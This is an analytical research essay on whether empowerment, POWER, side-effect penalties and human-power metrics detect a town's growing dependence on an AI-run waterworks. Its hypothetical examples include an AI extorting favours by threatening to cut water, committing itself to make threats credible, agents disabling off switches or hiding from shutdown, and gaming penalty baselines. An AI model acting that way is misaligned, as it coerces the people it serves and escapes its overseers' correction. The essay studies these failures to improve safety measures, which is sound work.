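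The cases also depend on how the modeller describes outcomes. The states above record whether the plant is running, but suppose the AI senses only whether water comes out of the taps. While the manual plant is open, water comes out whatever the AI does, so the AI has one outcome, with 0 bits of empowerment and POWER of 1/2. After the closure it has two outcomes, with 1 bit of empowerment and POWER of 2/3. Both measures now rise when the town loses its alternative, even though the town still follows its script. But the size of the rise doesn't reflect the size of the loss, since the AI would gain the same 1 bit if the closure only meant that the town had to fetch water from a nearby well. And if the AI could detect a difference between its own water and the manual plant's, it would have had two outcomes before the closure too, and neither measure would have changed.

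## When an option count does register dependence

An AI that senses only whether water comes out of the taps can bring about one more outcome once the town loses its manual plant. A defender of option-based measures can also count whatever the town would then do at the AI's demand. On this view, leverage through dependence is another source of options, like better pumps or more money, and the AI's scores did not change in the earlier cases only because the town followed a script.

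The definitions allow an option count to register dependence. By Tarsney's standard, for example, it makes no difference whether an agent widens its range of outcomes by turning a valve or by frightening a council.

### A town that weighs the AI's demands

To test the objection, replace the script with a *responsive-human model*, in which people react to the AI's demands and threats by choosing what is best for them. Each week the AI may ask the town for one of ten favours, such as cheaper electricity or a say in the budget. The cheapest costs the town 1 a week, the next costs 2, and so on up to 10. If the council refuses, the AI stops the plant. The council therefore grants any favour that costs no more than the withdrawal loss. (When the two are equal, let it give way.)

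While the manual plant is open, the town would lose 1 a week if the AI stopped, so the town grants only the smallest favour. The AI can bring about three outcomes: the plant stopped, the plant running with no favour, and the plant running with the smallest favour. A refused demand adds no outcome, because it ends with the plant stopped, which is already one of the three. After the manual plant closes, the town would lose 10 a week, so it grants any of the ten favours and the AI has 12 outcomes. Its empowerment rises from log₂ 3 (1.58 bits) to log₂ 12 (3.58 bits). If each arrangement can continue indefinitely, its POWER rises from 3/4 to 12/13.

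The ranking doesn't depend on any choice of goals either. The twelve outcomes available after the closure include the three available before it, so the AI is at least as powerful after the closure by the comparison of sets that Oberman uses, and the defender is right in this model.

The same rule gives new scores for the other cases of the waterworks.

| Case | Town's weekly loss if the AI stops | Favours the town would grant | Outcomes for the AI | Empowerment | POWER |
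|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual plant open | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.58 bits | 0.75 |
| Operators out of practice for three years | 4 | 4 | 6 | 2.58 bits | 0.86 |
| Operators out of practice for ten years | 8 | 8 | 10 | 3.32 bits | 0.91 |
| Manual plant closed | 10 | 10 | 12 | 3.58 bits | 0.92 |
| Town outgrows the manual plant | 11 | 10 | 12 | 3.58 bits | 0.92 |
| Upgraded AI, pipeline from the next town | 0.5 | 0 | 16 | 4 bits | 0.94 |

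In the first four rows both measures rise with the loss, though POWER hardly rises once the AI has several options. The fifth row scores the same as the fourth because the town has no more favours to grant. The AI in the last row scores highest even though the town would grant it nothing.

The size of the rise depends on the list of favours. If the AI could ask for several at once, the town would still grant only the cheapest while the manual plant was open. After the closure, it would accept any of the 43 combinations that cost at most 10 in total, including the one with no favours. Adding the outcome in which the plant is stopped makes 44 outcomes, or 5.46 bits. Suppose instead that the ten favours are to paint the pump house in one of ten colours, each at a cost of 1 to the town. The council would agree to any of them even with the manual plant open, so the AI would have 12 outcomes from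 the start and the closure would add none.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* proves more generally that an interface can give its user unlimited empowerment over things irrelevant to every goal the user might have, and so score higher than an interface that would let the user achieve all of those goals. POWER with independent random rewards has a similar weakness, since it gives a choice of colours as much weight as a choice of budgets.

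### What the rise requires

The AI's options grew because the council believed the AI would stop the plant if refused. If the council knows the AI's goal and the AI cannot bind itself in advance, the threat works only when the AI would rather stop the plant than run it without a favour. That is true for half of all random goals, and an AI with one of them can choose among all the outcomes. With any other goal, the AI would keep the pumps on after a refusal, so the council can safely refuse. The AI can then choose only between running and stopping, and its best result averages 2/3. Averaging the two halves gives a POWER of 0.71 before the closure and 0.79 after it. The closure adds half as much as it did when the council believed every threat, and it adds nothing for an AI that only wants the water to flow.

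Such an AI could gain by giving up an option, like the driver who tears off his steering wheel. Suppose it removed its own ability to run the plant unless it had received a favour. It would then have to stop the plant if refused, so the council would believe any threat to do so. This would leave the AI 11 possible outcomes (the stopped plant and the ten favours) and raise its POWER to 11/12, or about 0.92. If the town follows the script instead, the same step would leave only the stopped plant and lower the AI's POWER from 2/3 to 1/2.

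The AI also needs a way to communicate its demand, and the sealed AI with one lamp can't do so directly. Four weeks of lamp signals allow 16 patterns, enough to tell ten favours apart, but only if someone in the town learns to read them.

The option count also depends on how the town responds. If a law barred the council from giving in to threats, the AI would have only its original two outcomes, however much the town needed water. Emerson's equation of power with dependence likewise assumes that need leads people to yield. The rule above lets the AI take everything up to the town's full loss. If the council could bargain that down to half, it would grant favours costing up to 5, and the AI would have 7 outcomes and 2.81 bits. Because the council acts on what it believes, it would grant all ten favours if it wrongly believed that its operators could no longer run the manual plant. The AI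 would then score 3.58 bits, although the town would really lose only 1.

Empowerment rises only if the AI can also sense the favours. If the AI's only sensor shows whether its pumps are running, its empowerment stays at 1 bit no matter how many favours it could extract.

### How published measures treat the other players

For a measure to register dependence, researchers therefore have to model how people would respond to demands. Several groups have extended POWER and empowerment to settings with more than one agent, but they mostly hold the other agents' behaviour fixed.

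Stavrianos's definition scores a player against fixed strategies in a Bayesian game, where each player privately receives a type that sets the player's goal, and then all players choose their actions independently. Turner first considered defining a player's POWER against opponents who do their worst to the player on every goal, but decided that this wasn't quite right. Under that definition, the town would have lost power when the manual plant closed, because the most it could secure against a hostile AI would have fallen from 9 to 0.

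In a constant-sum game, the players' rewards always add up to the same total. The main result is that their POWER adds up to at least that total, and equals it only if every player is already responding as well as possible to the others (a *Nash equilibrium*). For example, suppose Ann and Bob each show one side of a coin. Ann wins 1 from Bob if the sides match, and Bob wins 1 from Ann if they don't, so their rewards always sum to 0. If both always show heads, Ann can get 1 by staying with heads and Bob could get 1 by switching to tails, so their POWER sums to 2. Bob's mistake counts twice, as Ann's win and as his own chance to do better. If both toss fair coins, neither can expect more than 0, and their POWER sums to 0.

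Stavrianos infers a principle of "power-scarcity", in which one player's gain in POWER tends to come at another's expense as players improve. A commenter found this obvious, since anyone who plays a constant-sum game better leaves less for the others. Turner answered that he had at first expected the sum to be constant whatever the players did. The theorem doesn't cover the waterworks, because the town and the AI can both be better off if the plant runs than if it stops.

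Players in these games all move at once, so they can't react to each other. A modeller can include reactions by treating a whole plan as a single action. If the town's plan is "grant any favour costing up to 10", the AI's POWER is 12/13. If the plan is "refuse everything", it is 2/3. Both plans can be part of a Nash equilibrium, even if the AI would rather run the plant than stop it. In one equilibrium, the AI threatens to stop the plant and the town gives way, so the threat is never tested. In the other, the town would refuse anything, so the AI asks for nothing and runs the plant. The modeller has to choose the town's plan before the definition gives a number, and the equilibrium condition alone doesn't settle that choice.

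Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, and his collaborators avoided this ambiguity in a series of forum posts from 2022 by fixing the human's behaviour before training the AI. They simulated a human and an AI on a grid. The human first learned the best policy for each of many random goals while the AI moved at random. The researchers then froze the human's policies and trained the AI, with goals of its own, against each of them. This order represents an AI that learns so much faster than people that their behaviour is effectively fixed by comparison. Finally, they calculated both agents' POWER for every pair of positions and checked whether the pairs that gave one agent more POWER also gave the other more.

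Even when the two agents had unrelated goals, their interests tended to conflict. On a three-by-three grid, the correlation between the human's POWER and the AI's was about −0.5, and it rose to zero only when their goals had a correlation of about 0.2. The human generally had less POWER where the AI had more places to go. The AI's POWER hardly depended on where the human stood, which the researchers attribute to how easily the AI could exploit the human's fixed policy.

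A larger experiment used a maze of 31 cells, giving 961 pairs of positions. At first the two agents could pass through each other. A new rule then stopped them from sharing a cell, which left 930 pairs and let either agent block the other. The rule reduced the conflict between agents that cared mostly about immediate rewards, because both had less POWER when they stood next to each other. It increased the conflict between far-sighted agents. The AI had the most POWER where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor at the upper right.

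The trapped human comes close to being a dependent person, since he has one way out and the AI can close it. If the corridor had a second exit, the AI couldn't hold him there. But he can't offer the AI anything to let him go, and his policy was frozen when the AI had no aims. The AI probably benefits because each reward in these experiments attaches to a pair of positions, so an AI that controls where the human stands controls more of what it is rewarded for. The experiment shows that POWER can rise when a person lacks an alternative, but it leaves out bargaining, which is how a supplier usually profits from that lack. The researchers describe their conclusions as resting on anecdotal examples, not a systematic investigation.

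Heitzig and Potham, whose robot is meant to preserve people's power, allow for a little more reaction. In their model the human policy doesn't depend on the robot's policy, but people can respond to the robot's past actions because those actions shaped the current state. If the state recorded the AI's demand and the closed manual plant, the modeller could write a human policy that grants the favour. But the people in the model couldn't judge whether the AI would carry out its threat. They would respond the same way to an AI that always stops when refused and one that always bluffs, unless the state included a history that distinguished them.

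*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* goes further in letting the parties adjust to one another. Agents take turns choosing the random signals that would give them the most control over their own futures, each treating the others' signals as noise, until none can improve. The paper tested this on two pendulums joined by a tendon. The stronger agent came to dominate when their strengths differed, and the two cooperated when their strengths were similar. However, the agents adjust only how they signal. None decides whether to grant another's request, and noise from other agents can only lower an agent's score. A town's willingness to do whatever the AI asked would therefore add nothing to the AI's empowerment.

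### What a higher score leaves out

So the thesis does not hold for all option-based measures when the model includes people's responses to demands. Published models often leave out the demands or the responses, so their scores would still miss this kind of leverage, but better modelling can fix this.

Even then, the score doesn't show why it rose. Suppose the manual plant is still open and the AI has 3 outcomes. The AI's owner then buys equipment that lets the AI flush any one of nine water mains, and the town stays as independent as before. The AI now has 12 outcomes, 3.58 bits and a POWER of 12/13, exactly as if the manual plant had closed. The cause matters to anyone who wants to reduce the AI's power, because reopening the manual plant would reverse an increase caused by its closure but not one caused by the equipment.

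The score also doesn't show who the AI has power over. An AI that could get one small favour from any of ten towns, each with a good alternative to the AI, has 12 outcomes, and so does an AI that could get any of ten favours from a single town that can't do without it.

One variant of empowerment, *transfer empowerment*, measures how much one agent's actions can affect what another agent later senses. *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (2018) uses it for computer-controlled opponents in video games. If the townspeople notice only whether they have water, the AI's transfer empowerment over them is 0 bits while the manual plant is open and 1 bit after it closes. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (2020) instead measures the effect on the other agent's next action. If we simplify by ignoring the surrounding state and looking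 only at which favour the town grants, if any, the AI's score over the town rises from 1 bit to log₂ 11, or 3.46 bits.

But someone can influence people who don't depend on them. A person who always eats at whichever of eleven restaurants a friend recommends gives that friend 3.46 bits too, and would lose very little if the friend stopped making recommendations. Oberman's measure of an adviser's power is also specific to the person affected. It is based on how far the adviser can move that person away from what they would do by default, and it would count the friend as powerful for the same reason.

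The defender can fairly reply that the total is all someone needs to predict what an AI could achieve. A town deciding whether to allow an AI more equipment might reasonably care how many outcomes it could bring about, whatever the source, and a single scale makes the sources comparable. This is a reason to prefer the responsive model to the scripted one. But the modeller could work out which favours the town would grant only by knowing what it would lose if the AI stopped. The score rose from 1.58 to 3.58 bits because the modeller had already entered a loss of 1 before the closure and 10 after it.

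## What side-effect penalties record when people's alternatives disappear

Researchers also use option-based measures to train AI systems to disturb their surroundings as little as possible. A designer who rewards a robot for carrying a box across a room may forget to mention the vase in its path, and nobody can list everything a robot should leave intact. One remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the change in what the robot could do afterwards. Such a penalty compares the AI's current options with those in a reference situation, the *baseline*. It might therefore register the loss of the town's manual plant, if that loss changes the AI's options relative to the baseline.

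### Two penalties

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* splits penalties of this kind into a baseline state and a measure d of how far the current state deviates from it. At each step the AI receives:

task reward − β × d(current state; baseline state)

The designer picks β, the weight of the penalty. The simplest choice for d is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state. But then any irreversible act costs the maximum, and an agent that has broken one vase can break a hundred more for nothing. *Relative reachability* avoids this by considering every state s. With R(x; s) for the reachability of s from x:

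d = average over all s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

States that have become harder to reach add to the penalty, and states that have become easier to reach add nothing.

Each state of the waterworks is defined by whether the AI's plant is running and whether the manual plant is usable, which makes four states. When the AI takes over, its own plant is idle and the manual plant works. Each week the AI decides whether to run its plant. Suppose it also controls a digger that could demolish the manual plant, which nobody could rebuild. Without discounting, all four states have a reachability of 1 at first. After a demolition, the reachability of the two states with a usable manual plant drops to 0, so the penalty, which is the average drop across the four states, is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5.

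*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP), the method of Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with a set of auxiliary goals. With Qᵢ for the attainable utility of goal i after an action:

PENALTY(action) = sum over i of |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|

The AI then maximises its task reward minus λ × PENALTY/SCALE, where λ is another weight and SCALE is the sum of the attainable utilities after doing nothing. If doing nothing means waiting in the store room, SCALE for the hospital robot's three goals is 10 + 8.1 + 8.1 = 26.2. Going to ward B gives a PENALTY of 0.9 + 0 + 0.9 = 1.8, or 0.07 after scaling. If the ward door locks behind the robot, PENALTY is 9 + 8.1 + 0.9 = 18, or 0.69 after scaling.

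AUP penalises gains in the AI's abilities as well as losses, because it uses the absolute value of the change. Turner and his co-authors chose this with shutdown in mind. If people are about to switch an agent off, hiding from them increases what it can achieve for almost any goal, so a penalty on decreases alone would not discourage hiding.

### Three baselines

The *starting-state baseline* is the situation in which the AI began work. The *inaction baseline* is what would have happened if the AI had done nothing since then. The *stepwise inaction baseline* is what would happen if the AI did nothing at the current step only, given everything it has done so far. "Doing nothing" means taking an action with the same effect as the AI being off for that step.

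Small experiments on grids of squares showed why the choice of baseline matters. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer who will eat it. When the baseline was the starting state, the eaten dish counted as a loss, so agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty took the sushi off the belt. Researchers call this *interference*. Both inaction baselines prevented it, because the customer would have eaten the sushi even if the agent had done nothing.

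In another grid, a vase is about to fall off a conveyor belt and break, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. Under the inaction baseline, the vase counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact, so many agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. This behaviour is called *offsetting*. The stepwise baseline penalises each action only once, which removes the incentive to offset.

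Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison on five grids. Only AUP with the stepwise baseline and forward planning behaved well on all five. A version with the inaction baseline failed the vase test, and a version that counted only decreases disabled its off switch. The version with the starting-state baseline also failed the off-switch test, and it stopped a pallet that was on its way to a person. The penalty used random goals, and as few as five were enough.

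The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact a moment later, and by the time it breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that step. The usual fix is an *inaction rollout*, which compares the predicted future if the agent acts and then stays idle with the predicted future if it stays idle from that step on.

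### Four events at the waterworks

In the first case, the AI demolishes the manual plant, and the penalty is 0.5 against every baseline. The penalty recurs every week from then on under the first two baselines but applies only once under the stepwise baseline, because in later weeks the plant is gone whether or not the AI acts.

Now suppose the town closes the manual plant because the AI works well. The council will close it after the first year if the AI's plant has run in at least 40 of the 52 weeks, and the AI's plant runs in all 52. The starting-state and inaction baselines both record the loss, since the manual plant was open at the start and would have stayed open without the AI. The stepwise baseline gives no penalty in the week of the closure, because the AI's choice that week makes no difference. If the state description includes the number of weeks run so far, the stepwise baseline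 gives the penalty in week 40, when closure becomes unavoidable. Otherwise it never records the closure.

The third event is the fading of the operators' skills. If the state records only whether the manual plant is standing, no baseline registers it. If the state also records skill, and a month of practice would restore it, the AI can bring the skill back simply by stopping its own plant, which makes the operators run theirs. Skilled operators are then still within the AI's reach, so the undiscounted penalty stays at zero. It becomes positive only when the last people who could teach the job have retired. (Oberman points out a related gap for AI advisers, which can build reliance through messages that don't change what a person does at the time.)

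Finally, the AI stops supplying water after the manual plant has closed. The AI's plant was idle at the start and would be idle if the AI did nothing, so stopping adds nothing to the penalty under any baseline.

| Event | Starting state | Inaction since the start | Inaction this week only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI demolishes the manual plant | 0.5 every week after | 0.5 every week after | 0.5 once |
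| Town closes it because the AI works well | 0.5 every week after | 0.5 every week after | One penalty in week 40 if the state includes the count, otherwise 0 |
| Operators' skills fade | 0 until the loss is permanent, and only if the state records skill | Same | At most one penalty, when the loss becomes permanent |
| AI stops supplying water | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty for the demolition is 0.5 whether the manual plant's water was worth 9 to the town or 1, because the formula counts states without weighting them by their value to the town. Adding a goal such as "the town has water" to AUP doesn't solve this, because the AI can achieve that goal with its own plant, so its attainable utility is the same after the demolition as before. The demolition raises AUP's penalty only if some goal refers to the manual plant itself. The town can no longer get water without the AI, but the penalty measures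 only the AI's ability to provide it.

People can lose alternatives for reasons unrelated to the AI. If the company across the river goes bankrupt on its own, the AI's leverage rises, but both inaction baselines correctly give a penalty of zero, because the AI didn't cause the bankruptcy.

### Stopping as the zero point

The penalty for stopping is zero by design. Turner and colleagues write that the stepwise baseline "ensures that not acting incurs zero penalty", and they welcome the passivity that AUP encourages. Doing nothing is a safe option for a factory robot that might spill paint, but not for an AI that is the town's only source of water. If that AI stops supplying water, the withdrawal loss is 10 a week and the penalty is 0.

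With discounting, the AI is penalised more for running the plant than for stopping it. At a discount factor of 0.9, relative reachability with the stepwise baseline gives a penalty of 0.025 for every week in which the AI supplies water, because the idle state is one step further away when the plant is running than when it is already idle. This makes the AI's threats to stop more believable. If β is 10, running the plant lowers the AI's reward by 0.25 a week, and the share of random goals for which it would rather stop than run the plant without a favour rises from half to about 72%.

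AUP could still discourage the AI from using its leverage to make demands, although the leverage itself would not appear in the penalty. Gaining a say in the town's budget would increase the AI's ability to achieve many goals, and AUP penalises such gains.

A defender can also reply that the task reward keeps the AI supplying water, and that the penalty serves a different purpose. This is right as long as the reward is well designed, but researchers proposed these penalties for cases where the reward may be wrong. The designer also sets the reward for a week of water in advance, so it doesn't increase when the manual plant closes and the town has more to lose.

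Dependence can also hide other kinds of damage. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* gives the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. The car would crash if the agent did nothing, so the agent is not penalised for spilling coffee in it. Suppose the local dairy's cows would die after a week without water. While the manual plant is open, an AI that poisoned the cows would be penalised, because they would have lived if it had done nothing. After the plant closes, the cows would die if the AI did nothing, so it would not be penalised for poisoning them. AUP would even penalise the AI for keeping them alive, because their survival departs from the baseline.

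The paper on the winding road suggests a better default for the driver, such as following the road, but notes that such a default is hard to define for tasks in general. For the waterworks, the default could be to keep pumping. The penalty for stopping would then be 0.025 in the first week, for the time it would take to restart, whether the manual plant was open or closed.

### Larger tests and a recent successor

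*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test environment and noted that both penalties needed further research before anyone could use them in large, changing worlds. SafeLife is a game built on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns points for tasks such as creating grey cells, and its side-effect score measures how much the green cells at the end differ from what they would have become without the agent.

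In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied AUP to this game with a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration. Side effects fell to 28%, 63% and 39% of an unpenalised agent's on three tasks, and to about three quarters on a fourth. On the most chaotic task, where they fell to 39%, the agent also earned 11% more reward than the unpenalised one, but it earned less on another task. When the researchers raised the weight of the penalty far enough, the agent stopped moving.

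In SafeLife, an agent that never disturbs the green cells gets a perfect side-effect score of zero. Nobody in the game needs anything from the agent, so these results are little evidence of what the penalty does when people rely on the agent's work. The literature of the time left that question open. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) observed that existing work had studied only a single agent's effects on its environment. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) found the early results promising but important problems still unsolved.

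*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adapts AUP to language-model agents. Several overseers, which can be smaller models, score each proposed action and a cautious baseline action, and the penalty is the sum of the absolute differences between each overseer's two scores. The weight on the penalty increases after harmful outcomes and decreases after harmless ones. In tests on coding tasks and text-based games, the violation rate closely matched the researchers' target.

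The overseers don't have to measure the AI's own reach, so one of them could score how well the town is supplied. But the method's guarantee assumes that always taking the baseline action does little harm. That assumption fails if the baseline is to do nothing and the town has no other water. The paper also allows the baseline to be the least harmful action by some known measure, which at the waterworks would be to keep pumping.

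### Counting other people's futures

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) argue that side effects matter because we may want the AI to do something else in the same place later. Their agent earns a bonus for being able to complete possible future tasks, each of which is to reach some state. The bonus for a task is γⁿ, where n is the longer of two times: how long the agent would take to reach the state, and how long an imaginary agent would take if it had followed the default policy, such as doing nothing, since the start. The agent therefore earns no bonus for tasks that would have become impossible anyway.

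If nothing in the world is random, this gives the same incentives as relative reachability. The paper differs in its argument for measuring from the start. Suppose an agent leaves a house to go to the shop, and wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door, even if it then closes it, so it has no reason to do so. A baseline from the start gives it a reason to close the door. By the same reasoning, an AI at the waterworks would have a reason to let the operators practise before their skills were lost for good.

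In the grid experiments, an agent without the bonus caused one side effect per run in two simple grids, and two and three respectively in two puzzles with boxes and coins. An agent using the exact version of the method caused none in the three grids where that version could run. With a neural-network approximation, which could also run on the largest puzzle, the agent caused between 0.12 and 1.04 per run. But the future tasks are still the AI's own, so a task such as "supply the town" remains easy for the AI after the manual plant has gone.

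Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, make the change that dependence requires and reward the agent for what other people can expect. When the agent finishes its work, it receives its own reward plus a bonus:

γ × α × average over V of V(final state)

V is an estimate of how well others will do from a given state on, and α is a "caring coefficient" that the designer sets. A second version replaces V(final state) with the smaller of V(final state) and V(starting state), so the agent loses reward for leaving people worse off but gains none for leaving them better off.

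In this set-up the other people act after the agent has left, so V measures how well they manage without it. If each week is scored by the town's loss compared with having the AI's water, a week scores −1 with the manual plant and −10 without it. At a discount factor of 0.9, the future after the AI leaves is worth −10 with the plant and −100 without it. Unlike the earlier penalties, this one grows tenfold when the town loses its alternative, as the withdrawal loss does. It also treats demolition, closure and lost skills alike, as long as V accounts for them.

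The penalty applies only when the agent finishes, however, and a waterworks AI may never finish. The paper acknowledges that agents may avoid finishing to escape the penalty. It proves that they won't if there is no discounting, every step lowers their total reward and some policy is sure to finish, but an AI that earns a reward for each week of water doesn't meet those conditions. The more the town would lose if the AI left, the stronger the AI's reason to stay, and while it stays it has no reason to restore the manual plant.

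A further version has everyone act at once and gives the agent a share α of the others' rewards at each step. Stopping the water would then reduce the AI's reward by α × 1 while the manual plant is open and by α × 10 after it closes. This is the first of these formulas in which the penalty for withholding service grows with dependence. But the AI's reward falls only if it stops the water. On the day the plant closes, the town still has water, so the AI's reward doesn't change.

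The experiment with this version involves a small case of dependence. Two agents each have to build a box in a factory that has only one key. A selfish first agent leaves with the key and scores −24, while the second can't finish and scores −123. Returning the key would lower the first agent's score by 1 and raise the second's by 90, so the first agent returns it if its caring coefficient is above 1/90. The total score then improves from −147 to −58. If the coefficient is above 1, the first agent lets the second use the key first, and the total stays at −58.

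These versions need information that the earlier penalties don't. The designer has to know or guess how much the people affected value each outcome, and put different people's values on one scale. The published models also use fixed policies for the other agents, so nobody bargains with the agent or gives in to it.

They also penalise useful services. Suppose the town closes the manual plant because the AI's water is better and the town would rather spend the upkeep money on a school. An AI that has to leave one day is penalised as if it had demolished the plant, and V doesn't include what the town saves while the AI works. The AI could avoid the penalty by running its plant for only 39 weeks of the first year, but the town would lose 1 for each of the other 13. Any service good enough to displace an older one, such as a bridge that puts a ferry out of business, creates the same incentive.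 A designer could lower α to protect such services, but that would reduce the penalty for demolition by the same proportion, because none of the formulas records whether the town chose to give up its plant.

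## Measures of human power, and whether they count the AI's help as the human's own

The penalties in the last section mostly measure what the AI can do, so most of them miss the town's loss of its manual plant. Other researchers measure how much a person can do and reward the AI for increasing it. They have to decide whether to count abilities that the person has only with the AI's help as the person's own. If they do, growing dependence on the AI can look like a gain.

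### Assistants that maximise a person's empowerment

In the simplest version, an assistant is meant to maximise its user's empowerment, so it can be useful without knowing what the user wants. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, call the usual measure *effective empowerment*. It is the mutual information between the actions the person actually tends to take and the state a few steps later. Ordinary empowerment is instead the largest value this information could reach if the person's actions were randomised in the best way.

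Even this is hard to compute in large environments, so developers use approximations. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, mention one by Du and colleagues, which uses the variance of the states a person would end up in by acting at random.

Effective empowerment, like ordinary empowerment, includes the assistant in the channel. Suppose a hospital patient who can't walk has a porter to wheel him to one of three rooms. If the porter takes him wherever he asks, and he is equally likely to ask for each room, his effective empowerment is 1.58 bits. If the porter picks a room at random, the patient ends up in each room just as often but has 0 bits, because his requests make no difference. Yang and colleagues count this sensitivity as an advantage over reachability, which can stay the same when someone else controls where a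 person goes.

The patient would also have 0 bits if the porter went home. Effective empowerment counts any help that responds to a person's actions as that person's own, so you can't tell from the 1.58 bits that the patient needs the porter for all of them.

### Counting the goals a person can attain

Heitzig and Potham replace the channel with a list of goals. A goal is a set of states that the person might want to bring about, and the AI doesn't try to guess which goal she has. For each goal, the AI first predicts how she would act if she had it. The prediction allows for her habits, mistakes and expectations about other people, and it assumes she plans as if the AI will do the worst thing for her goal that it hasn't ruled out by a binding promise.

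The AI then calculates the probability that she achieves each goal if she acts as predicted and the AI follows its real policy. Her power is the base-2 logarithm of the sum of the squares of these probabilities. If she can achieve any of k goals for certain, the sum is k. Squaring favours reliable options, so two goals she can achieve for certain add up to 2, while four she can achieve half the time add up to only 1.

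Suppose a robot can do either of two tasks and a person has two buttons. If the robot has promised what each button does, she presses the right one and her power is 1 bit. Without a promise, she expects both buttons to fail her and presses one at random. Even if the robot secretly plans a fixed response to each button, she gets the task she wants only half the time. Squaring that chance for each task and adding the results gives 2 × 1/4 = 0.5, so her power is log₂ 0.5 = −1 bit. An AI that maximises this measure therefore has a reason to make promises. Heitzig and Potham say they assume the worst case to create this incentive, not to describe people realistically.

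One test of the measure used a small grid where a locked door stood between a person and her goal. The robot earned reward only for increasing her power, with every open square counted as a possible goal. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way. She could then get through even if the robot were removed. But a robot that opened the door whenever she came and locked it behind her could score almost as well, as long as she could rely on it.

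In August 2026 the follow-up, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derived a similar formula from axioms. One axiom is that adding a goal the person can't attain leaves her power unchanged. Another is that her ability to attain a goal depends only on how likely different courses of events are, given how she, other people and the AI behave. Under this axiom, a goal she attains with the AI's help counts the same as one she attains by herself.

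The follow-up also leaves the model of human behaviour open, so a designer can assume that people expect the AI to go on as before. Whatever the designer assumes, the measure allows for people's mistakes. Heitzig and Potham calculate that an AI would not offer a person as many options as possible, because she would choose wrongly too often. For example, if she picks the right one of six options about 60% of the time and the right one of ten about 45% of the time, she scores slightly higher with six.

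### Ten projects for a town

Suppose the council of the waterworks town might want any one of ten projects next year, such as a library, a swimming pool or a dairy. Two of them need no water. Before the AI came, the manual plant supplied enough water for any of four others, so the council could carry out any of six projects. The AI's plant supplies enough for any of the ten. If the AI stopped after the manual plant had closed, the council could carry out only the two that need no water.

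| Stage | Goals, counting the AI's help | Goals the council can secure whatever the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI | 6 (2.58 bits) | 6 (2.58 bits) |
| AI running, manual plant open | 10 (3.32 bits) | 6 (2.58 bits) |
| AI running, manual plant closed | 10 (3.32 bits) | 2 (1 bit) |

The follow-up's formula gives the numbers in the middle column if the council expects the water to keep flowing. From the first row to the last, this column rises from 6 to 10 while the other falls from 6 to 2. The closure itself doesn't change the middle column. An AI that maximised that column's number would therefore have no reason to object to the closure, and it would score higher if the council spent the savings on making an eleventh project possible.

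Before the AI has promised anything, the total under the 2025 formula falls from 6.04 to 2.08 when the manual plant closes. Without a promise, the model's council assumes that any project relying on the AI's water will fail. If it wants one of those projects, all ten choices seem equally likely to fail, so it picks the right one a tenth of the time, which adds 0.01 to the total. But an AI that maximises this measure would promise to keep pumping, because the total would then be 10 whether or not the manual plant was open.

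If nothing can break the promise, 10 is the right answer. The promise is certain in the model, but a real plant could break down or pass to an owner who doesn't honour it.

There is a good case for counting the AI's help. People usually count what they can do with electricity and roads among their abilities, and a council that wants to know which projects to plan for next year needs the number 10. An AI that earned reward only for the last column would get nothing for supplying water if it was able to stop doing so. But a council deciding whether to close the manual plant needs to know about the fall from 6 to 2.

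### What a person can secure whatever the adviser says

Oberman's *guaranteed value* applies the idea behind the last column to an AI that can only give advice. Let ε be the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. She picks a policy for the rest of her behaviour, which may depend on what has happened so far but not on the messages. The adviser picks the messages that are worst for her. If u is what she wants and x is the current state, her guaranteed value is:

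W(x, ε) = max over her policies of min over messages of her value for u

Suppose that in each round she can do a worthwhile task, which gives 1, or an easy one, which gives 0. Left alone, she always does the worthwhile one. If she follows advice 30% of the time and the adviser always recommends the easy task, she averages 0.7 a round, and no policy of hers can secure more. Oberman repeats the calculation for every possible u, so that a person's power is a whole family of numbers. He proves that none of them rises as ε increases, provided that the adviser could recommend anything that she might do by herself. (His model also lets the adviser's messages raise ε over time.)

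Assuming the adviser sends the worst possible messages, however unlikely they are, is a moral choice as well as a technical one. Oberman connects it with Philip Pettit's republican idea of freedom as non-domination, in which a person is unfree if somebody else could interfere with her choices at will, even if they never do. Under the worst-case assumption, a kind adviser and a malicious one leave her with the same guaranteed value if she follows both equally often.

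The AI's kindness is counted in a separate index, which measures how much worse off a person is than she would have been with no AI. The index adds the harm from changes in her situation to the control she has lost by following advice, then subtracts a credit for help she actually receives. Applying the same calculation to the town's projects gives a loss of 6 − 2 = 4 from the closed plant, 0 for lost control, and a credit of 10 − 2 = 8 for the AI's water. The total is −4, a net gain, so the loss from the closed plant is visible only when the terms are reported separately.

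The worst case also includes harm the AI could do beyond withdrawing its help. At the waterworks, the worst the AI can do is stop helping. If it could also flood the library site, the council could secure only 1 project, although it could still attain 2 if the AI just stopped helping.

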